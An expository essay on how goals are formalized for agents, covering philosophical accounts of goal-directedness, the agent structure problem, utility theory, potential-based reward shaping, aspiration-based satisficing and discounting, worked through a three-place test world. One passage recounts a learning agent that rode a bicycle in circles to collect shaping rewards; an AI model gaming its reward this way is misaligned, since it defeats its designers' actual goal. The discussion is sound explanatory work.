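Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that if a goal is whatever state a system ends in, the system can never fail, and the main goal of every living thing is to die. They suggest that goals are temporary attractors that are nested inside larger ones and disappear once satisfied. In their example, someone who wants ginger ale finds none in the refrigerator, so they look in the pantry and then go to a shop. The change of method shows that an attempt failed, even though the final state does not. Visit is similar, since C attracts the agent only until the agent has been there.

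A goal may also remain unreached because the occasion never arises. Tugby discusses a case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches by a mousehole but no mouse appears. The cat's behaviour is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. The obvious solution is to say that the cat would chase and catch a mouse if one appeared. Every policy in the test world already includes such counterfactuals.

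Tugby argues that such definitions run into the same problem as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen if someone struck the object. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat is still waiting for a mouse, even though it would not catch one if one appeared.

We could require the cat's relevant inner properties to stay the same during the test. That handles the salmon, but not a bird of prey that regularly misses its mark because of confusing shadows. Nothing inside the bird has changed, yet it would wound its prey when its goal is to kill. The definition can also produce too many goals, since the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared.

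Adding "unless something gets in the way" to the definition does not help much. A complete list of obstacles would be endless, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition reduces to the claim that the outcome would occur unless it didn't. Without claiming that every counterfactual definition must fail, Tugby recommends exploring the view that goal-directedness is a real property of a system that explains these counterfactuals rather than consisting in them.

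These problems are less serious inside a formal model. Suppose that moving the agent to B also changed its policy from "always go to A" to "always stay put". The agent would not return to A, but we could still look up what the original policy prescribes at B. With a cat there is no policy to look up, and disturbing the cat to find out its goal may change that goal.

### Goals in biology

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether plastic and persistent processes have enough in common to form a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how people classify things. Tadpoles become frogs, injured salamanders regrow limbs, and salmon find the streams where they hatched. All of these processes reach their end points reliably, but we can't learn how one works by studying another. Human action fits the pattern poorly, because people often abandon a goal after one failure,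 and we still say they had it.

Okasha sees two options. One is to accept that people project goals onto nature, grouping these processes together because they all look like deliberate action. The other is to look for a shared mechanism, most plausibly an internal state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A salmon could then have the goal of reaching a stream that has dried up, because it would still have an internal representation of the stream. It is less clear that this works for development, because something in a tadpole's genome would have to represent the adult frog.

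In the test world, an inner representation of the target could make an agent easier to redirect. One agent stores the name of a place, A, and always goes to the stored place. Another has a list with a separate entry for each of the three places, and every entry is "go to A". They behave identically, but to make C the only target, we would have to change one item in the first agent and at least two in the second. Flint calls the ease of such a change retargetability. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) likewise proposes intervening on a system to test whether it stores information about a goal or only appears to have one.

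### The agent structure problem

A system may behave like an agent without having the inner structure of one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) develops John Wentworth's question of under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Altair provisionally defines this structure as a model of the world, a way to plan with it, and a representation of what the agent values.

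The set-up has two parts, a policy and an environment. At each step, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and chooses an action, and the environment changes in response. We run every policy in every environment of some class, score each policy's overall performance, and keep those that score well. We then ask whether the remaining policies have agent structure.

The class of environments needs to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, and success meant reaching the end, a policy of keeping to the left-hand wall would always succeed without a map or a plan. In the test world, "always go to C" is just as simple and works perfectly if the goal is C, so success there is very weak evidence of structure.

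Performing well in a variety of environments does not guarantee agent structure, because a giant look-up table could list the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It would perform as well as an agent without planning. But such tables grow quickly. With three possible observations at each step, a table needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows just for sequences of ten observations. Altair therefore proposes limiting the length of a policy's description. A short policy that matches the table must compress it, and the hope is that the compression takes the form of agent structure. Another way to exclude a table is to add environments that it has no rows for.

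The limit must not be too strict, because very short programs might all perform poorly, so Altair sets it no lower than the length of a policy that really is an agent. Altair hopes for a result that gives the least agent structure a policy could have, given its length, running time and performance. This is not yet a conjecture, because "amount of agent structure" has no definition. A disproof, which Altair would find just as exciting, would show that good performance across many environments does not require anything like an agent inside the policy.

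The performance score also requires a way to compare outcomes. The most natural choice is expected utility, which needs a number for each state and a probability for each environment. Altair suspects that it may be enough to order the states from worse to better, without specifying by how much, because a system can count as optimising if it moves up that ordering.

An ordering of states does not always rank policies, because each policy produces a collection of paths, one for each environment. Suppose C is better than B and B is better than A. One policy ends at B in two environments, while another ends at C in the first and at A in the second. Which policy performs better depends on how much better C is than B and how much better B is than A, and the ordering does not include this information.

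## A value placed on the final state

If each final state has a number, and not just a rank, an agent can choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If A, B and C are worth 0, 0.7 and 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take B. If B is worth only 0.3, the agent should gamble.

A target set is the special case with only two values, a high one for states in the set and a low one for all others. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, show that the plan with the better chance of reaching the goal always has the higher expected utility only in this case. Suppose states A, B and C have values 0, 0.7 and 1, and the goal is C. A plan with a 0.6 chance of ending at C and a 0.4 chance of ending at A has an expected utility of 0.6. A plan that certainly ends at B has a higher expected utility, 0.7,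 even though it never reaches the goal.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers can come from an agent's choices between gambles. A gamble, or lottery, assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state the theorem with four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries:

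- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is at least as good as M, it remains so when the agent faces the same chance of getting some third lottery N instead, and vice versa.

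The argument for independence uses a coin toss that has already happened but whose result is hidden. If the coin landed heads, the agent gets N whatever it chooses. If it landed tails, the agent gets its choice of L or M. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so the agent should choose as if there were no coin.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them by its average. The value of a lottery that gives outcome x with probability p(x) is then

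u(lottery) = Σₓ p(x) u(x),

and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher value. To find u for the three places, set u(C) = 1 and u(A) = 0, then look for the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a certain B and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. That p is u(B).

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so u is unique only up to scale and origin. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves all preferences unchanged. For example, the values 0, 0.7 and 1 represent the same agent as 10, 24 and 30. The agent's preferences do fix the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the step from A to B is 7/3 times as large as the step from B to C.

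The theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. If outcomes are final places, the agent has to be indifferent between two routes to C. Preferring the route through B violates no axiom, but the model can't express this preference. It could if outcomes were whole paths, which is how Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define them. Valuing only the final state is therefore a further assumption that the four axioms don't support.

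### The horizon as part of the goal

Suppose the agent in the test world starts at A at time 0. It gets a reward of 1 if it is at C at time T, and nothing otherwise.

| Behaviour | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | C | C | C | C |
| Detour | B | C | C | C |
| Visit | C | A | A | A |
| Circuit | B | C | A | B |
| Stay | A | A | A | A |

With T = 1, Direct and Visit are optimal. With T = 2, Direct, Detour and Circuit are optimal, and Visit is worthless. With T = 3, only Direct and Detour are optimal, but Circuit is optimal again at T = 5, 8, 11 and so on. The goal "be at C at the end" is therefore incomplete until the modeller specifies T.

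The reward also doesn't depend on the route. The agent can move to C from any place in one step, so a third of all possible paths end there, whatever the horizon. With T = 10, that is 19,683 paths out of 59,049. On one of them, the agent waits at A for nine steps and moves to C on the tenth. This path earns the same reward as Direct.

No terminal reward on the three places picks out Visit alone. Visit is in the same place as Direct at time 1 and in the same place as Stay from time 2 onwards, so no choice of reward values can separate it from both. Circuit is the only one of the five at B at time 4, so a reward for being there then would single it out. But an agent that waited at A for three steps and then moved to B would earn the same reward, so the reward does not express a goal of going round.

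### Preferences that ignore the path

In some activities only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where how the athlete performs matters. Swimming fits only if the state includes the elapsed time, since otherwise every finisher would end in the same state.

A fifth axiom, path-obliviousness, covers such cases. If two lotteries over paths from one starting state are replaced with two from another starting state that lead to the same final states with the same probabilities, the preference between them must stay the same. This must hold even when the lotteries are equally likely parts of larger ones. It follows that two paths with the same start and end are equally good, and that the utilities of successive stretches of a path add up, though a weaker axiom is enough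 for the second result.

If every state is reachable from some state s₀, preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a path from s to s′ has the utility

u(path) = φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ, the potential function, gives each state a number. To construct φ, choose any value for φ(s₀). For every other state s, take any path from s₀ to s and add its utility to φ(s₀). The choice of path makes no difference, because all paths from s₀ to s are equally good. A path from s to s′ then continues one from s₀ to s, so its utility must be the difference between the two potentials.

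We can also compute this utility one step at a time, paying the agent the change in potential at each step:

[φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + [φ(s_T) − φ(s_{T−1})] = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. With potentials of 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, the first three steps give:

| Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
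|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detour | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Visit | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since the agent always starts at A, a terminal reward equal to φ gives the same ranking. A reward given at every step can therefore express a goal that concerns only the final state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of a path that never ends as the limit of its running total, if that limit exists. Direct and Detour have a utility of 3, and Visit and Stay have a utility of 0. Circuit's total repeats 1, 3, 0, so it has no limit, and we cannot compare Circuit with the others. A modeller can omit the horizon only if the running total of every behaviour being compared has a limit.

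### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers in reinforcement learning often add rewards to guide an agent while it learns, which is called reward shaping. These extra rewards can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

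In Klassen's simplified version, the bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no additions. These additions are changes in a potential that rises by 3 with each position toward the goal, so they cancel over any loop.

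Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove the general result. It allows for a discount factor γ, by which rewards are multiplied once for each step of delay. A designer can choose any potential function Φ and add to each step from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions telescopes as before:

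F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γ^(T−1)F(s_{T−1}, s_T) = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore loses Φ(s₀) in total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With γ = 0.9 and the potentials from the table, an agent following Direct gains 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 on its first step and loses 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 on each later step. After discounting, those losses add up to 2.7, so the total is zero, the same as for Stay.

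Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any change other than a potential-based addition or a rescaling of the rewards can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the agent's world. Potential-based additions are safe without that knowledge, and Klassen adds that they also preserve near-optimal policies.

A good potential makes learning easier by approximating how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. In one of the test problems that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, receives a reward of −1 per step, and moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent eight squares away makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so it needs about ten steps to reach the goal. A suitable potential for its position is therefore −10.

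Without discounting, the result holds only if the final state has the same potential under every policy. Klassen's version therefore assumes a single end state that every policy reaches. The test world with a horizon of three steps has no such state. If the agent had no other reward there, adding the changes in potential from the table would turn five equally good behaviours into two good ones and three bad ones. So these additions express a goal only when different policies can end in different states.

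### Partly met goals and deadlines

Haddawy and Hanks surveyed 67 papers on planning algorithms from conferences in 1992, 1994 and 1996, and found that 55 defined success as the goal being true at the end. They wanted planners to also account for partial success, lateness and cost, while keeping explicit goals. An unstructured utility function would be general enough, but a planner using one might have to complete each plan before evaluating it.

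A model can account for partly met goals by ranking a few descriptions of the state and giving each a utility. Suppose the goal is to have block B on top of a red block. Having B on nothing has utility 0, having it on a block of another colour has utility 0.7, and having it on a red block has utility 1. Some goals allow no partial credit. If a truck must be both loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., achieving only one of the two has utility 0.

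When an agent has several goals, the simplest version of Haddawy and Hanks's model multiplies the utility of each by a weight, adds the results, and includes a term for resources such as fuel. The weights make it possible to compare plans when two goals conflict, which Wellman and Doyle's definition did not. If "reach C" has a weight of 0.6 and "never leave A" has 0.4, Direct is better than Stay. Adding the utilities is valid only if the value of meeting one goal does not depend on whether the agent meets the others. Loading and fuelling the truck do not meet this condition, so Haddawy and Hanks treat them as parts of one goal.

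Deadlines require them to look at more than the final state. They define the deadline as the earliest time at which meeting the goal has value, and the horizon as the time after which it has none. The utility of a course of events is a weighted sum over the times in between,

U = Σᵢ kᵢ u(aᵢ),

where aᵢ is what the agent has achieved at time i and the weight kᵢ falls as i increases.

In the numerical example, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes, and lateness matters over 40 one-minute steps. Delivering x tons is worth 10x, multiplied by a weight that falls evenly from 40/820 at the first step to 1/820 at the last. Two tons delivered at the first step are therefore worth 20 × 40/820 = 40/41, two tons at the second are worth 39/41, and one ton at each is worth 39.5/41 in total.

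| Plan | Possible deliveries | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 chance of one ton at each of the first two steps, 0.5 chance of two tons at the first | 39.75/41 ≈ 0.970 |
| Second | 0.6 chance of two tons at the second step, 0.4 chance of two tons at the first | 39.4/41 ≈ 0.961 |

The first plan is slightly better because it is likely to deliver more of the tomatoes early. A terminal reward for the total delivered would be the same for both plans, since both are certain to deliver two tons.

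Tomatoes beyond the fourth ton have no value, so the value of a late delivery depends on how much has already arrived. Haddawy and Hanks preserve the sum by counting only the first four tons delivered. Changing the description of the world keeps the form of the goal simple here, as it does when a record of past visits makes Visit stationary.

The same method can score Direct above Detour, which reaches C later. Suppose being at C is worth 1/2 at time 1, 1/3 at time 2 and 1/6 at time 3. Direct then scores 1, Detour and Visit score 1/2 each, Circuit scores 1/3 and Stay scores 0. Visit scores only for its time at C, not for returning home.

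### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

With all these goals, the agent must still get as high a value as it can. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement because maximising a badly specified score can lead to extreme or nonsensical actions. The agent's goal is instead an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measured quantities, such as apples bought and money spent. "Buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each" is an aspiration in three quantities, and neither more fruit nor less spending counts as better.

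A range for the value of the final state is a special case. Suppose that at time 4, state A is worth 0, B is worth 0.7 and C is worth 1. Direct and Detour then end with a value of 1, Circuit with 0.7, and Visit and Stay with 0.

| Goal | Acceptable behaviours |
|---|---|
| Maximise the expected value | Direct, Detour |
| Expected value of at least 0.6 | Direct, Detour, Circuit |
| Expected value from 0.6 to 0.8 | Circuit |
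| Expected value of at most 0.1 | Visit, Stay |

The aspiration of at least 0.6 is a form of satisficing, which means accepting anything good enough. An agent with this aspiration accepts Circuit as well as the behaviours a maximiser would accept. The range from 0.6 to 0.8 excludes the maximum.

An agent can also meet an aspiration by choosing randomly between behaviours. If it follows Direct with probability 0.7 and Stay with probability 0.3, its expected value is 0.7, which is within the range from 0.6 to 0.8, although neither path's own value is. Whether an agent meets its aspiration therefore depends on its policy, and observing a single path may not be enough to tell.

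To find such policies, Dima and colleagues first compute which expected totals are possible from each state and after each action. The agent then picks an action by any method. If the totals possible after that action fit the aspiration, it can take that action. Otherwise it randomises between that action and one whose possible totals miss in the other direction, with probabilities that bring the average back into range. It then sets a suitable aspiration for the next state and repeats the process. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original aspiration was achievable, the expected total is guaranteed to fall within that aspiration.

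The method assumes that the agent never returns to an earlier state, so in the test world the state has to include the time. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8, the agent can move freely for the first three steps, because all values from 0 to 1 are still possible from every place. On the last step it could go to B, or it could choose at random, going to C with probability 0.8 and to A with probability 0.2.

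This freedom can be dangerous, because an acceptable average can result from two unacceptable extremes. Dima and colleagues propose using the freedom to choose between actions to reduce the variance of the total, stay close to a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, since that would bring back the problem that aspirations were meant to avoid. Much of the safety therefore has to come from how the agent chooses among acceptable policies, which the aspiration does not specify.

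## A discounted sum of rewards along the path

A discounted sum of rewards is the standard way to write a goal in reinforcement learning. It gives the reward at each step a weight, and the weights shrink by the same factor from one step to the next. Because they never reach zero, the sum needs no deadline. Haddawy and Hanks's delivery model also gives every minute a weight, but its weights fall by equal amounts until a deadline.

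If the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ at time t, its discounted return is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … = Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ),

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. A reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps counts for 0.35 when γ is 0.9, but for only 0.001 when γ is 0.5.

### The five behaviours

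Suppose the agent in the test world gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at C. It starts at A at time 0, so Direct earns its first reward at time 1, and its return is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

| Behaviour | Times at C | Return | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1, 2, 3, … | γ/(1 − γ) | 9 | 1 |
| Detour | 2, 3, 4, … | γ²/(1 − γ) | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Circuit | 2, 5, 8, … | γ²/(1 − γ³) | 2.99 | 0.29 |
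| Visit | 1 | γ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Stay | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct is the best of the five for every γ above 0. Direct and Detour were equally successful under the target set {C}, but here Detour scores slightly lower because it arrives one step later.

The order of the other behaviours depends on γ. Detour beats Visit if γ²/(1 − γ) > γ, or γ > 0.5. Circuit beats Visit if γ²/(1 − γ³) > γ, or γ + γ³ > 1, which holds for γ above about 0.68. An agent with a low γ prefers one early trip to C over returning every third step for ever, because most of the later visits are discounted to almost nothing. The reward function therefore doesn't fully specify the goal without γ.

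Changing the reward can change which behaviour is optimal. For example, a reward for being at A makes Stay optimal. However, some behaviours cannot be singled out by any reward that depends only on the present step.

### The Bellman equation

The return from any moment is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next moment. If V(s) is the highest expected return from state s, then

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)].

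This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It lets an agent choose one action at a time instead of comparing infinite paths. In the test world with γ = 0.9, staying at C gives V(C) = 1 + 0.9V(C), so V(C) = 10. Going from A to C is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying at A for a step or going to B is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because either action leaves the agent one move away from C.

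A computer can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating the calculation with the result. If it starts with 0 everywhere, its estimates for C are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and each round reduces the distance from 10 by a tenth. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the general rule that, for any two guesses, each round shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times what it was. All guesses therefore converge on the same solution. Without discounting, this procedure may not converge.

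### Reasons for discounting

One reason to discount rewards is to keep the sums finite. Without discounting, Direct, Detour and Circuit would all have infinite returns, so we could not rank them by their totals. If no reward is larger than 1, a discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The first 44 steps account for all but 0.1 of that maximum. When γ is 0.5, the maximum is 2, and the first five steps account for all but 0.1 of it.

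Discounting can also represent a risk that the process will end. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples are someone shutting a robot down and an engine failing in bad weather. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, the chance that it is still running at time t is γᵗ. An agent that cares equally about all the rewards it receives before the process stops should then maximise the discounted return. With a 0.1 chance of stopping at each step, an agent following Direct spends an average of nine steps at C.

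This interpretation requires the risk to be the same in every state and after every action, so it does not suit a robot that is more likely to break on stairs. The agent must also know the risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that using a single γ amounts to being certain of a constant failure rate. Suppose the chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The chances of surviving one, two and three steps are then 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The second is 76% of the first and the third is 81% of the second, so no single γ fits them. Surviving is evidence that the risk is low, so each further step looks safer than the last.

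The third reason is impatience, a preference for having good things sooner. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the study of choices between sooner and later rewards to the economist John Rae, who in 1834 listed several psychological motives behind saving and spending. One was the uncertainty of life, which Rae thought made sailors and soldiers spend freely. In a 1937 article, Paul Samuelson combined all these motives into a single discount rate.

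*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) explains that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much each extra unit of income is worth to a person. He proposed to infer this from how the person spreads spending over time, which required an assumption about how people weigh the future. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this form. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's rapid adoption largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

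The model gained more authority when Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that impatience follows from postulates that do not mention it. Koopmans's original version applied its axioms to every possible programme of consumption, which had the unintended effect of putting a limit on utility. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repair this and state the central axioms as follows:

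- Sensitivity: what happens in the first period sometimes makes a difference.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: a preference between two ways of filling the first two periods does not depend on what comes afterwards.
- Stationarity: if two programmes start with the same thing, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which is better.

They also assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that every programme is exactly as good as some constant one, and that a sufficiently remote future makes little difference. Preferences satisfy all these conditions if and only if a discounted sum of utilities represents them, with a unique discount factor between 0 and 1. Roughly, stationarity makes the ratio between the weights of successive periods constant, and the condition on the remote future keeps that ratio below 1. The theorem concerns quantities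 that vary continuously, such as amounts of food, so it does not apply directly to three separate places.

Independence is hard to defend as a general rule. It implies that someone's choice between Italian and Thai food tonight should not depend on what they ate last night. Samuelson and Koopmans acknowledged that there is no strong reason to accept this. An agent with an errand at C also violates independence, because a trip there is valuable only if the agent won't go there later anyway.

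None of these arguments shows that every agent should discount. Keeping sums finite is convenient for the modeller, while the risk of stopping is an assumption about the world and impatience is an assumption about the agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while researchers in reinforcement learning often treat it as a setting they can tune. But tuning it can change the goal, as when raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves Circuit from below Visit to above it in the ranking.

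A single discount factor may also be too restrictive. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody has shown that fixed discounting suits preferences in general, and derives from axioms a form of discounting in which the factor may depend on the state and action. The factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

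### Why exponential discounting keeps plans consistent

Weights could fall with delay in many other ways. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asks when someone who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it later if everything goes as expected.

Let λ(d) be the weight of a reward that is d steps away, with λ(0) = 1. Seen from time τ, the weight of time t + 1 relative to time t is

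λ(t + 1 − τ)/λ(t − τ).

The plan remains the best if this ratio stays the same as τ advances. Since the delay t − τ shrinks as time passes, the ratio must be the same at every delay. If we call it k, then λ(1) = k, λ(2) = k² and, in general, λ(d) = kᵈ. This is exponential discounting, with k in place of γ. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

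Now suppose the weight on a reward d steps away is 1/(1 + d), a form of hyperbolic discounting, and the agent can have 10 at time 3 or 16 at time 5. At time 0 these are worth 10/4 = 2.5 and 16/6 = 2.67, so the agent plans to wait. At time 3 they are worth 10 and 16/3 = 5.33, so it takes the 10. An agent that discounts exponentially never changes its mind in this way. With γ = 0.9, the two extra steps reduce 16 to 12.96, which is still more than 10, so the agent prefers to wait whenever it compares the two. With γ = 0.5, they reduce it to 4, so the agent plans from the start to take the 10.

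According to Strotz, people who discount inconsistently keep abandoning their plans and become spendthrifts if they don't notice the problem. If they do notice it, they can remove their own future options, as Odysseus did by having the crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

Inconsistency comes from weights that depend on how far away a date is, not from caring about particular dates. In Strotz's example, a person especially wants champagne on 26 September, their birthday. That preference stays the same as the day approaches, so it creates no conflict. An uncertain risk of failure need not create one either, even though the weights it produces are not exponential. In the earlier example, an agent that has survived one step raises its estimate of surviving the next from 0.7 to 0.757, and 0.757 is the ratio it used when it made its plan.

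Strotz shows only that consistency requires exponential discounting when weights depend on delay alone. He does not claim that people discount this way, or that they are irrational if they don't.

Consistency also explains why an endless process with discounted rewards has a stationary optimal policy. From any time t, the remaining return is γᵗ times the return of an agent starting from the same state, so the best action doesn't depend on the time. With a fixed deadline, it can. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a basketball player should attempt a shot from beyond half court only in the last seconds of a game.

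### Turning a target set into a reward

A modeller can write the goal of reaching a target as a reward in several ways. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) describes a set-up in which target states are absorbing, which means the agent cannot leave them, and carry no penalty. The agent gets a reward when it arrives, or a penalty for each step until then. The modeller can also ignore time and maximise the probability of arrival, as in MAXPROB.

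If C is the target and the prize is 1, the five behaviours score as follows. C is absorbing, so only the part of each path up to the first arrival at C counts.

| Behaviour | Discounted prize, γ = 0.9 | Total cost, 1 per step | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| Visit | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | infinite | 0 |

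All three express "reach C" and not "reach C and remain", so none of them distinguishes Direct from Visit. The first two rank the behaviours in the same order, and the third only separates Stay from the rest.

They differ more seriously when the agent can fail. Suppose a risky route reaches the target in one step with probability 0.75 and otherwise permanently breaks the robot, while a safe route always arrives in four steps.

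| Route | Discounted prize, γ = 0.9 | Expected total cost | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | infinite | 0.75 |
| Safe | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 4 | 1 |

The discounted prize favours the risky route, and the other two favour the safe one. The safe route has the larger discounted prize only if γ⁴ > 0.75γ, that is, if γ > 0.909.

The random stopping time explains this result. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that maximising a discounted prize is the same as maximising the probability of arriving before a random stopping time. With γ = 0.9, the three extra steps of the safe route carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, slightly more than the 25% risk of breaking the robot. If the stopping time represents a real danger, the risky route is the sensible choice. If the modeller chose γ only to make the calculation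 converge, the agent risks breaking the robot to avoid a danger that does not exist.

The two goals are easy to confuse. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) sets γ below 1, gives a reward only for reaching the goal, and describes a policy's value as directly proportional to its probability of reaching the goal. This is true if all successful paths have the same length, but the two routes show that it is false in general. The error does not affect the paper's test for places that every route must pass through, because that test depends only on whether a value is above zero.

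A goal with several parts creates another difficulty. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) proposes turning a planning goal into a reward by rewarding the agent for each goal fact that is true when it chooses to end the task. This can lead the agent to quit early, although the paper treats it as straightforward that the agent will complete the whole goal as quickly as possible. Suppose there are two goal facts, each worth 1, and one is true at the start. Ending the task at once earns 1. If making the other fact true takes seven steps and γ = 0.9, doing so first earns 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96, so the agent should quit with half the goal unmet. A higher γ solves the problem in this case, and so does a single reward for meeting the whole goal.

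### Step costs and dead ends

A penalty at every step makes permanent failure infinitely bad, because the penalties accumulate forever. If every route carries some risk of permanent failure, as with the climbers on Everest, every route has an infinite expected penalty, so expected penalties cannot rank the routes.

Discounting the costs makes them finite, but it changes the goal. If the agent reaches the target after T steps, its discounted cost is

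1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Only γᵀ varies, and it is the discounted prize, so a discounted step cost and a discounted prize represent the same goal on different scales. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost is (1 − 0.675)/0.1 = 3.25 for the risky route and 3.44 for the safe route, so the agent again chooses the risky route.

The modeller can instead leave the costs undiscounted and set a finite penalty D for failure. Kolobov and colleagues show that imposing D only at dead ends can make a state worse than a dead end even though the agent could still reach the goal from it. Suppose D is 10, and the only action in some state costs 1.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of being in that state is 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, compared with 10 at a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and incur D.

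In the example with two routes, the expected loss is D for giving up, 1 + 0.25D for the risky route and 4 for the safe route. The agent should give up immediately if D is less than 1.33, take the risky route if D is between 1.33 and 12, and take the safe route if D is above 12. Kolobov and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty D, the best policies are the same as those that put the probability of success first. Choosing D makes explicit how much delay the agent should accept to reduce the risk of failure, which would otherwise be implicit in the choice of γ.

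### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

If there is no natural reason to discount, we can score a policy by its average reward per step over an ever longer period:

lim (1/T) × (expected total reward over the first T steps), as T → ∞.

If each step at C gives a reward of 1, Direct and Detour have an average reward of 1, Circuit has 1/3, and Visit and Stay have 0. The scores are always finite without a discount factor.

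The average ignores rewards earned in any finite stretch of time. An agent that waits at A for a million steps, then goes to C and stays there forever, also has an average of 1, and Visit's trip to C adds nothing to its average. The measure is useless for tasks that end, because the agent earns no reward afterward and every policy averages 0, whether it succeeded or not.

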